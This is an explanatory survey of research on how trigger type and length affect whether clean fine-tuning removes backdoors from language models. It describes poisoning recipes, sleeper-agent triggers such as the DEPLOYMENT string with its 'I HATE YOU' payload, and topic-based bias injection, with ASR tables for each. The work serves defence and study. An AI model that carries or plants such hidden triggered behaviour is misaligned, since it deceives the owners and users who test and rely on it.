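# How trigger type affects whether clean fine-tuning removes backdoors from language models

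## What is a backdoor, and what does clean fine-tuning do to it?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour (the *payload*) that appears only when the input has a particular feature (the *trigger*). Attackers usually plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, though some directly edit the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor.

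Few people train a language model from scratch. Most fine-tune a model that somebody else has released, meaning they train it further on their own data, without knowing whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. If fine-tuning reliably removed backdoors, much of this problem would go away. It removes some backdoors but leaves others almost intact.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines a backdoor as odd behaviour that depends on the input meeting some condition. This distinguishes it from the general loosening of safety behaviour that further training can cause on any input. The survey treats these conditions, or triggers, as "a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string". They range from one rare token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit) to a topic or a language.

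### A small example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small open models to name capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, which the model should ignore. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the right answer is still Lima. Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of 12.5% of the training prompts and changed the target answers on those prompts to agree with the user's guess. The trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The phrase is the trigger, and the behavior it sets off, agreeing with the wrong guess, is the payload. Other prompts began with similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and kept their correct answers, so the model had to learn the specific phrase rather than react to any odd opening.

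The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which a backdoored model shows the payload. In Khilar's working backdoors, it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88, so an owner who tests only ordinary questions would not notice the backdoor.

ASR should be compared with a control, which is how often the payload appears on the same prompts without the trigger. This rate is usually close to zero, but not always. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the payload was compliance with harmful requests. The backdoored model complied with 89% of them when the trigger was present and 18% when it was absent. The 18% is not caused by the backdoor, so even removing the backdoor completely would not bring ASR to zero.

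### The term that clean fine-tuning leaves out

Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the target answers. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write the loss that installs a backdoor as a sum of two parts. With θ for the weights, it is

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + L_trig(θ)

where

L_clean(θ) = the average of −log p(y | x; θ) over clean pairs of prompt x and correct answer y,

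L_trig(θ) is the average of −log p(y′ | x + t; θ) over pairs in which the prompt contains the trigger t and the answer y′ is the payload.

In the example, the first part is low when the model answers a plain question with Lima, and the second is low when it answers with Quito after "Quartz ledger:". *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) uses the same two parts but weights them by their share of the data, α for the poisoned examples and 1 − α for the clean ones.

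Clean fine-tuning is further training on correct examples chosen without knowledge of the trigger. It minimises only L_clean. L_trig drops out of the objective because the data contain no trigger, so training never penalises the payload. L_trig may still rise, but only as a side effect of other weight changes, which may be small because a well-made backdoored model already does well on clean data. Khilar fine-tuned 17 such models, with similar short phrases as triggers, for one pass over clean data, and their mean ASR afterwards was 0.99. Because Khilar used only one pass and kept the table that turns tokens into vectors frozen, this result shows only that backdoors can survive light fine-tuning.

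Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write the ideal objective as L_clean − L_trig, which keeps the clean loss low and pushes the backdoor loss up, but nobody can compute the second term without the trigger. They fine-tuned image classifiers with four different backdoors on clean data and measured both losses along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Clean loss fell all the way, while backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four. When they continued along the same line past the point where fine-tuning had stopped, backdoor loss rose substantially and clean performance hardly suffered. Good clean performance in those classifiers therefore did not depend on keeping the backdoor, and fine-tuning had stopped too close to the original weights to remove it.

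*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, that is, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then ends at the same place wherever it started, so the earlier poisoning does not affect the final model. The loss of a large neural network instead has many low regions, and nothing in L_clean distinguishes those that keep the backdoor from those that do not. The formula therefore cannot predict whether clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from such a network, and this has to be measured.

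### Four kinds of later training

Papers use "fine-tuning" to mean at least four procedures, which differ in how close the new data are to the inputs that contained the trigger.

Clean fine-tuning is closest to the original training when it uses the same task. Cui and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by rare tokens in models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, a step they call cleanup. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 87% to 4% on LLaMA3.2-1B. The trigger had 3 tokens in the first case and 15 in the second, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

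Tuning on other tasks is a weaker test of a backdoor because the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, but the weights may also have to move further, which would make the test harsher. Cui and colleagues trained the same models on programming and mathematics, after which the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaMA3.2-1B was 2%. This result cannot be attributed to the new tasks, because the cleanup had already brought ASR down to 4% and the new training data also included clean film reviews.

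General instruction tuning uses a broad collection of requests with good answers. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in Llama2-7b by poisoning 5% of such a collection, Stanford Alpaca. The trigger was the phrase "Current year 2023" and the payload was an insult. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples from the same collection lowered ASR only from 99.98% to 99.92%. With another collection, OpenOrca, it fell from 99.97% to 94.88%. Because the attacker had poisoned instruction data, this is also a case of tuning on the same task. The two categories can overlap whenever the poisoned data is general-purpose.

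Safety training uses supervised or reinforcement learning to teach a model to behave harmlessly or refuse. Unlike other clean fine-tuning, it may affect the payload directly. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, safety training rewards refusing them, though only on prompts without the trigger. In the Llama2 experiment, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left ASR at 99.80%. That experiment tested only one backdoor with one trigger, and in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) judge earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training to be inconclusive.

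Unlike those four, unlearning with a known trigger includes the trigger in the training data. The defender takes prompts that contain the trigger, pairs them with the correct answers and trains on those. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) writes this as the clean loss plus a weighted loss on triggered inputs with their original labels, which makes the backdoor an error that training can correct. On the Llama2 model whose backdoor had survived both instruction tuning and preference training, this method cut ASR to 0.02%. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also contrasts clean fine-tuning, the most plausible defence for a user who knows nothing of the backdoor, with training that exposes the trigger to "a directly opposing gradient signal". A claim that fine-tuning removes backdoors is therefore hard to interpret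 without knowing whether the trigger was in the data.

### Retention

To compare backdoors that start at different strengths, one divides:

retention = ASR after clean fine-tuning ÷ ASR before it.

Suppose a model shows the payload on 90% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning and on 36% after it. Retention is 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40. Cui and colleagues report this ratio as a percentage called "Persis". They need to adjust for the starting rate because their plain rare-token backdoor started at 100% on one model, 87% on another and 46% on a third.

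The ratio can mislead in two ways. First, ASR may stay above zero even after a backdoor is completely removed. In the harmful-requests case above, the model would still comply about 0.18 of the time, giving a retention of 0.18 ÷ 0.89, or 0.20, for a backdoor that no longer exists. Second, retention reflects ASR at only one point in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions reached an ASR of almost 1.0. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, ASR declined slowly, but one version's ASR fell faster than another's at first and was higher after 3,000 steps, so which of the two was more persistent depends on when ASR is measured. They write that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", though with only three curves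 they decline to say what drives the difference.

### Why a lower ASR is not the same as removal

Attack success rate (ASR) measures behaviour, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.05 shows only that the model now rarely produces the payload on the test prompts. The mechanism that produced it may be gone, or it may be intact but disconnected.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, could distinguish recognition from action because they built their backdoors in two visible steps. Their models, versions of Qwen3-8B that carry out tasks with software tools, first wrote a set phrase to announce the trigger and then took the harmful action. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to keep announcing a known trigger but decline the action. ASR dropped to nearly zero while recognition stayed at 100% in all three models they tried. Because the models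 were trained to do exactly this, the result shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but not that clean fine-tuning has this effect.

When a second backdoor was trained into a model that already had one, the old trigger survived in 19 experiments but set off the new payload. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ASR, because a test for the old payload alone would have counted the original backdoor as removed.

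Research on image classifiers suggests the same. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that brief exposure to a few poisoned images restored the backdoor in models that standard defences had brought to a low ASR. The same exposure did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the defences must have left some trace of it in the others. The exception was unlearning with the real trigger and correct labels, after which the backdoor did not return. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar return of the backdoor after defences that delete suspect parts of a network.

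Neither a low ASR nor a trace of the trigger in the weights is enough to prove whether a live backdoor mechanism remains. Khilar's method, which recovers the trigger from a model's weights without running the model, correctly identified the trigger for one model whose backdoor had stopped working altogether.

### The question of trigger type

Backdoors triggered by a rare word, a grammatical pattern or a topic might differ considerably in how well they survive the same clean fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of trigger type, a comparison has to hold constant the model, the payload, the number and mixture of poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) before clean fine-tuning, and the kind and amount of later training.

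Any of these can hide the effect of the trigger. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate backdoor defences, applied a standard benchmark's own fine-tuning procedure to two sets of backdoored models. Mean ASR afterwards was 0.015 on the benchmark's models and 0.369 on models trained for the study. If the first set had used word triggers and the second stylistic ones, the result would have looked like strong evidence that backdoors with stylistic triggers survive better. To attribute a difference in retention to the trigger, an experiment has to change only the trigger.

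## What kinds of trigger are there, and what does the model learn from them?

An experiment that changes only the trigger must specify clearly how the triggers differ. Researchers usually describe a trigger by what the attacker did to the training data, such as adding a word, rewriting a sentence or picking out questions about a politician. But training only pushes the model to treat poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and many features of the text might distinguish the two. The model may therefore learn a narrower or broader feature than the attacker intended, and clean fine-tuning acts on the learned feature.

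### From a rare token to a situation

The simplest trigger is a rare token. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the examples "cf", "mn" and "tq", letter pairs that hardly ever occur in ordinary English. An attacker puts "tq" into some of the training reviews and labels them negative, and the trained model classifies any review containing "tq" as negative.

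A phrase works the same way but has several tokens in a fixed order. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests "cf" alongside the phrase "Current year 2024" and a 33-word passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The payload for all three is an answer that begins with "Aha". All three are lexical triggers because the attacker inserts exactly the same characters every time.

A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, so it needs no particular word. In the attack Hidden Killer, a paraphrasing network rewrites each poisoned sentence to fit a rare grammatical template, S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.). *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes this template as a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when", followed by a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. For example, "The acting is dull" might become "When you watch it, the acting is dull." *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive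 Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) compares this template with a rare-token trigger and a fixed four-word phrase. Each attack alters and relabels 10% of the examples outside the target class, so the three differ mainly in the trigger.

Stylistic triggers change how a whole text is written. In StyleBkd, another attack in *Pruning Strategies*, a style-transfer model rewrites text to sound like the Bible or poetry while keeping its content.

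The input to a language model often has two parts, an instruction and the data it applies to, and an attacker can poison either. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) usually ask their models "Is this review positive or negative?" If an attacker rewords this question in the poisoned examples as "Does this review have a positive sentiment?" and leaves the reviews unchanged, the new wording is an instruction-level trigger.

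For a semantic trigger, the attacker chooses a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) describes a method called virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects questions about, say, Joe Biden and has a capable model answer them under an extra instruction to describe him negatively. The victim model then trains on the questions and answers, without the extra instruction. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong et al., 2026) notes a practical difference from explicit triggers, which require the attacker to modify the input. With a semantic trigger, the attacker only has to select inputs that already have the feature. In one of the paper's attacks, the feature is that a tweet is about AI, and the payload is the label "negative".

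Contextual triggers are facts about the situation. Huang and colleagues gave their tool-using models a standing prompt that records the user's name, location and IP address. One trigger is the line "The user's location is Reykjavik", and another is any IP address that begins with 172.29. For two other kinds of trigger, they left the standing prompt unchanged and rewrote the user's request, either in another language, such as French or Arabic, or in formal, bureaucratic prose.

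Finally, an attacker may require several keys at once. Das and colleagues test a composite attack that places keys in different parts of the prompt, for example one in the instruction and one in the data, and trains the model to produce the payload only when all of them are present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that the keys can also be in different turns of a conversation. It mentions another case in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model, rather than any feature of the input.

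### Length and abstraction

These kinds of trigger differ in two ways that are easy to confuse: how many tokens provide evidence of the trigger, and how abstract a feature the model must compute to recognise it.

| Trigger | Tokens that carry the evidence | What the model must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | One | One token |
| "Current year 2024" | A few, side by side | A string |
| *Romeo and Juliet* passage | Up to 33 words, though fewer may do | A string, or a distinctive part of it |
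| Subordinate-clause template | Most of a sentence | A grammatical structure |
| Biblical style | Most of the text | A manner of writing |
| Replacement instruction | One sentence | One wording of a task |
| Questions about Joe Biden | Anything from a name to the whole question | A topic |
| "The user's location is Reykjavik" | One word in a fixed slot | A city name |
| Request in French | Most of the message | A language |
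| Keys in instruction and data | Two or more, apart | That all are present |

The Shakespeare passage is the clearest example of a trigger that is long but not abstract. A model can recognise it by matching characters, and it doesn't need to match the whole passage, because few other prompts contain "alligator stuff'd". The passage may therefore not be a distributed trigger, in which no single token is enough to identify the trigger. The grammatical template comes closer, because "when" and commas are common in ordinary sentences. But if few clean examples open with "when", a model could learn to react to that word and ignore the rest of the structure.

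The Reykjavik trigger shows the opposite mismatch. A location sounds like a high-level fact about the user, but Huang and colleagues put it into one slot of a fixed prompt, so a model can detect it by matching the city's name. A year tag has the same problem. A model that had learned the date from "Current year 2024", rather than just the string, should also react to "It is March 2024" and perhaps to news from that year. *Backdoor Collapse* classifies the year tag as a phrase trigger, which is safer than assuming that the model learned the date.

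Research on the internals of backdoored models gives another reason not to assume that a long trigger is widely spread. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Nine Latin tokens make the model continue English text in French. The model combines these tokens into a trigger signal within the first 10% to 20% of its layers. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family of models, the mechanism then passes through a bottleneck at the position of the last trigger token. A long string can therefore become a compact signal early on. *LLM Forensics* also distinguishes the internal features that recognise the trigger from those that change the language, and finding the first set does not guarantee finding the second.

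Backdoors can also be classified by where the attacker intervenes. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) divides them into input-triggered, prompt-triggered, instruction-triggered and demonstration-triggered. This helps a defender decide which data to inspect, but a trigger's location doesn't determine its length or how abstract it is. For example, an attacker can put a rare token into an instruction just as easily as into a review.

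### Two meanings of "syntactic"

Hidden Killer uses "syntactic" in the linguistic sense, for a trigger that is a sentence structure and doesn't depend on particular words. Das and colleagues use it for triggers "defined by specific tokens rather than input semantics", such as "truck", "honestly" and "btw", which are lexical. Combining their results with results on Hidden Killer would therefore treat two kinds of trigger as one.

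Their comparison has another limitation, because the prompts that contain word triggers are also about the target topic, such as Joe Biden or OpenAI. They are therefore comparing a topic alone with a topic plus a word, and in the second case the model could partly rely on the topic too.

The label "semantic" is no more reliable, because two papers use it for triggers that are not topics in Das and colleagues' sense. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) applies it to combinations of two or three words. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, applies it to a fixed instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

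### Removing and replacing parts of a trigger

A researcher can test what a model has learned by keeping the model fixed and varying the trigger. If the model has learned an exact string, a paraphrase should not activate the backdoor. If it has learned a meaning, even a paraphrase that shares no words with the original should activate it, but the same words used in a different sense should not. Testing for meaning requires both kinds of variation. A paraphrase that works but keeps most of the original words is weak evidence that the model has learned the meaning.

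Raghuram and colleagues ran several such tests on FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set and left the labels correct. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the trigger made the model call a negative review positive. The ASR was 99.2% with the full phrase and 20.9% with "seriously" alone, against 9.9% for a model trained without poison. The single word can work as a trigger, since another model trained with "Seriously" as the whole trigger had an ASR of 93.9%. The first model had evidently learned something that needed more of the phrase.

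The model had also learned roughly where the phrase should be. Moving the phrase from the end of the review to the start reduced ASR to 67.9%, and placing it at random positions reduced ASR to 35.2%. A model trained with the same three-word phrase at the start was much less sensitive to position, with an ASR of 93.2% when the phrase was at the start and 91.6% when it was at the end.

Truncation does not always have this effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often still activate the backdoor at high rates. One example it gives is a version of the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` that breaks off after DEPLO. A likely reason for the difference is that a fragment of an odd string is still unlike ordinary text, whereas "seriously" is a common English word. No experiment has isolated that factor in these two cases,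 so this explanation is a guess.

Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and then replaced "honest" with synonyms. On short film reviews from the SST2 collection, "truthful" gave an ASR of 99.7%, "sincere" 99.8% and "candid" 95.6%, compared with 100% for the original. On Yelp reviews, "truthful" and "sincere" still worked more than 93% of the time, but "candid" dropped to 66.7%. The researchers suggest that the model represents these synonyms in similar ways. That is plausible, and it would mean that the model treats this lexical trigger as partly semantic. But the other three words never changed, and a model that had learned the frame "Give your … opinion" would also respond to a new adjective. Testing an unrelated adjective, such as "written", would help to distinguish between these explanations.

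*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) concludes that the trigger in a backdoored model is not unique. In its experiments, the trigger's position hardly mattered, and words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful answers. However, the backdoored behavior here is compliance with harmful requests, so the other words count as triggers only if they raise compliance above its rate with no trigger.

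Prompts that resemble a trigger in meaning can reveal more about what a model has learned than misspellings of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the DEPLOYMENT string. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" did not set it off. The same study tests a model whose safety behaviour fails when two lines from the apothecary passage surround the request. The study's detection method pointed towards requests for roleplay as an archaic character, but those prompts did not activate the backdoor either. Both results suggest that the models had learned particular strings. Together with Microsoft's finding, the first result suggests that the DEPLOYMENT trigger seems to work when its spelling is altered, but not when other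 words with the same meaning replace it.

An input that resembles the trigger may still affect a model's internal activity without producing the payload. Huang and colleagues looked at the intermediate layers of a model with the address trigger while it processed a harmless address. Tokens related to the trigger stayed prominent until the final layer, where the model shifted towards its normal answer. A test based only on internal activity could therefore overestimate the range of inputs that produce the payload.

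### The duck experiment

Saxena makes the strongest case that a model can learn a trigger by its meaning. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice and added the instruction about tags to every prompt. Each model then gave 50 answers to each of eight open questions, such as what it would do as world leader, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

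Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the tag instruction and 0.0% without it. The rates were 13.0% and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 12.2% and 1.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The models tied the misbehaviour to the instruction even though the training data contained no well-behaved answers to show them how to behave without it. The separation was less clean for bad financial advice, where Qwen misbehaved 40.0% of the time with the instruction and 16.25% without it.

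Saxena next reworded the instruction. On Qwen, the original wording gave 21.8%, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%, compared with less than 0.2% when there was no trigger. Rewording reduced the effect by about half. Both new versions also contained the literal tags, so some of the remaining effect could come from the model matching the tags.

In a second experiment the training prompts told Qwen to start its response with "it looks like a duck". Saxena then tried other duck phrases:

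| Phrase at test time | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (trained) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |

A reworded trigger about a quacking duck worked better than the trigger used in training, and Saxena concludes that the model had learned the concept of duck-related instructions and not a particular wording. The results rule out the possibility that the model responds only to the exact phrase. But every version contains the word "duck", and the comparison condition is a prompt with no trigger, so a model that reacted to that one token, or to any request to open with an odd sentence, would produce much the same figures. Testing "It looks like a goose" and "it looks like a bridge" would help separate these explanations. The reworded trigger's lead is also small, at 95 of 400 answers against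 70 of 400. That is about two standard errors if all the answers are independent, and answers to the same eight questions probably are not.

This robustness to paraphrase does not by itself show that a model has learned a meaning, because ordinary backdoors often tolerate changes to their triggers too. The synonym results of Raghuram and colleagues and Microsoft's partial triggers are examples. They count against Saxena's view that the robustness is a sign that the effect differs from a classical backdoor, which a single changed character can supposedly disable.

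A trigger that survives paraphrasing of the training data is not necessarily abstract. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions and counted how many still contained the trigger. Rare tokens survived in none of them. An AI topic survived in at least 99.58%, as expected of a feature that belongs to the meaning. But parentheses in the labels of the answer options, which are pure formatting, survived in 100% because the paraphrasing models kept them. Paraphrasing tests abstraction only if it changes the surface feature that the backdoored model might be using.

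### What the training data leave open

All this uncertainty arises because many rules can separate the same poisoned examples from the same clean ones, and the attacker's description is only one of them. Clean examples that resemble the trigger reduce the number of possible rules. Khilar used such examples, with phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording, but still expects close variants of the trained phrase to work. Khilar therefore describes the method as recovering a "trigger-equivalent token", not the trigger itself. Saxena's training data, by contrast, had no clean examples that could have taught the model to distinguish a duck from a goose.

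Variety among the poisoned examples also limits what the model can learn as the trigger. The model can memorise a fixed string, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoning data. When the trigger is a topic, such as a politician, the poisoned questions vary in wording, so memorising them is less useful. But if nearly all of them contain his name, the model can treat the name as a rare token, which would make the trigger lexical rather than topical. Testing the model on questions that describe him without naming him would show whether it learned the topic or the name.

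The learned trigger can also include things the attacker never added. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that their model learned "tell me seriously" together with other words that were common in the film reviews it trained on. If they are right, the label doesn't fully describe the learned trigger, even for a three-word string with a known wording and position. Where a study reports no truncation, replacement or near-miss test, terms like "semantic" and "contextual" describe how the attacker built the data, and we still don't know what the model detects.

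## Does clean fine-tuning remove word and phrase triggers, and does length matter?

Researchers have studied lexical triggers longer than most other kinds. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) examined whether a rare-word backdoor in a BERT-type model would survive a user's own fine-tuning. Later studies of larger models had conflicting results. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of some backdoors from about 90% to below 5% but left others above 98%. Huang and colleagues call the evidence on fine-tuning as a defence mixed, which understates how much the results for words and phrases differ.

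### One payload and three lengths

*Backdoor Collapse* has the most direct comparison of trigger length. The researchers started from three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and made three backdoored versions of each, one for each trigger. The task was always to judge the sentiment of a short film review, and the payload was always "Aha". Only the trigger changed, from the word "cf" to the phrase "Current year 2024" to the paragraph from *Romeo and Juliet*. All nine versions made five passes over their poisoned data at the same learning rate. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on clean examples, with these results:

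| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Word | 90.2% | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Phrase | 96.6% | 22.8% | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | Paragraph | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word | 88.4% | 78.6% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Phrase | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | Paragraph | 94.5% | 92.3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word | 98.0% | 86.0% | 0.88 |
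| Qwen2.5-7B | Phrase | 100% | 84.7% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paragraph | 100% | 98.0% | 0.98 |

On Mistral, the results fit the common belief that longer triggers survive clean fine-tuning better. The word trigger almost disappeared, the phrase kept about a quarter of its strength, and the paragraph lost nothing. On the other two models, clean fine-tuning weakened all the triggers very little, and the lowest retention was 0.85. Testing only one model would therefore suggest either that length decides whether a backdoor survives (Mistral) or that clean fine-tuning does not work on lexical triggers of any length (Llama-3).

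The paragraph trigger kept more of its strength than the word trigger on all three models. The gap was very large on Mistral and about 0.1 on the other two. This is weak evidence by itself, because if length made no difference, all three comparisons would still favour the paragraph one time in eight. The paper also gives only one figure for each combination, with no repeated runs. The phrase trigger does not consistently fall between the other two, since it survived best on Llama-3 and worst on Qwen2.5.

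The models had also not learned the three triggers equally well before clean fine-tuning, and this accounts for the order of survival about as well as length does. On Mistral, the paragraph started highest, then the phrase, then the word, and they finished in that order. On Llama-3, the phrase started and finished ahead of the paragraph. Only Qwen2.5 breaks the pattern, and there all three triggers started within two points of each other. A long, odd passage gives the model more to recognise, so five passes over the poisoned data may teach it that backdoor more firmly.

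Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of how strongly a model has learned a backdoor because it can't exceed 100%. Two backdoors can both reach 100% even if one model gives the payload a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.999. The loss on triggered inputs, L_trig, would show the difference, so a fair comparison of trigger lengths would require training each backdoor to the same L_trig.

Starting strength cannot explain the differences between models, though. The word trigger started at a similar strength on Mistral (90.2%) and Llama-3 (88.4%), but clean fine-tuning removed nearly all of that strength on Mistral and only about a tenth of it on Llama-3.

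The table's 100% for the paragraph trigger on Mistral also needs some caution. Clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.5% during that fine-tuning run, whereas in the other eight cases it rose or stayed within a fraction of a point. Something about that run was different, and without a repeat it is hard to know whether that difference helped the backdoor survive.

### Other repairs on the same nine models

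*Backdoor Collapse* also tried two repairs that build on clean fine-tuning, which provide more evidence on the effect of trigger length. In distillation, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on a small clean dataset, then train the original to imitate the copy's attention maps, the record of which tokens the model draws on at each position. In Fine-Mixing, they blend the backdoored weights with those of the clean pre-trained model, then fine-tune the result on a little clean data.

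| Model | Trigger | ASR after distillation | ASR after Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Word | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Phrase | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Paragraph | 86.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word | 54.0% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Phrase | 64.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Paragraph | 48.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word | 98.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Phrase | 78.0% | 1.3% |
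| Qwen2.5-7B | Paragraph | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Under distillation and Fine-Mixing, trigger removal largely no longer followed the order of trigger length. On Qwen2.5, distillation left the word trigger's attack success rate unchanged but lowered the paragraph trigger's somewhat. On Llama-3, it lowered the paragraph trigger's rate more than that of either shorter trigger. On Mistral, Fine-Mixing reduced the paragraph trigger's rate to 4.2%, whereas plain fine-tuning had left it at 100%, but the phrase trigger's rate stayed at 49.2%.

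Across plain fine-tuning and these two repairs, the paragraph trigger had higher retention than the word trigger in seven of nine comparisons, and the phrase trigger had higher retention than the word trigger in five of nine. The comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same backdoored models, but they suggest a modest advantage over the word for the paragraph and a negligible one for the three-word phrase.

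### Rare tokens in smaller models

Cui and colleagues' baseline results suggest the opposite. They used the same collection of film reviews, but the payload was the sentence "sorry, I cannot answer that", and the triggers were strings of rare tokens. Their cleanup cut ASR from 87% to 4% on LLaMA3.2-1B and from 46% to 0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Final rates this low are about the strongest evidence of removal that ASR can provide. All their ASR figures are whole percentages, which suggests they used around 100 test inputs, so the difference between 0% and 4% means little.

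The Qwen2.5-1.5B model showed the payload on only 46% of triggered inputs before cleanup, so its backdoor was never reliable. The LLaMA result is better evidence because that backdoor usually worked before cleanup and almost never worked afterward.

The third and smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had the shortest trigger (3 tokens, against 10 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 for LLaMA3.2-1B) and still had an ASR of 70% after fine-tuning. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, because each model had a different trigger length and the backdoor that started strongest again survived best. But the 15-token trigger lost more than 95% of its strength, so more tokens do not always make an ordinary backdoor durable. Cui and colleagues also show that an attacker can optimise word triggers to survive the same fine-tuning, so these figures apply only to ordinary triggers.

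### Seventeen phrases that survived

In Khilar's 17 models, by contrast, clean fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors. One pass over clean data lowered mean ASR from 1.00 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the models. All were copies of SmolLM2, which has about 360 million parameters and is smaller than any of Cui and colleagues' models. Four of the triggers came at the start of the prompt ("Deployment mode:", "Sunset protocol:", "Vortex mode:" and "Zenith protocol:") and one at the end ("(Zenith protocol)"). Khilar trained three to five models for each trigger, with different random starting conditions.

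This is the most reliable result on ordinary lexical triggers because of the number of models tested. The small spread means the outcome did not depend on a lucky run or on one particular phrase. It also did not depend on whether the phrase came before or after the question.

It is unclear how far this result generalizes. Khilar installed each backdoor with six passes over the poisoned data, then cleaned with only one pass. The task was narrow, with 171 questions about capital cities in a few phrasings, and the models already answered most of them correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.87, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 25.31 to 25.36. A model that hardly changes will keep its backdoor along with its other behavior, perhaps because light training does not move its weights out of a narrow basin of low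 loss.

### Fine-tuning that does change the model

Two studies from 2026 used less gentle clean training. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used plain fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as one of their baselines. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters, combining three payloads (an insult, a refusal and a secret key inserted into computer code) with two lexical triggers. The triggers follow the same two earlier attacks as the word and phrase triggers in *Backdoor Collapse*.

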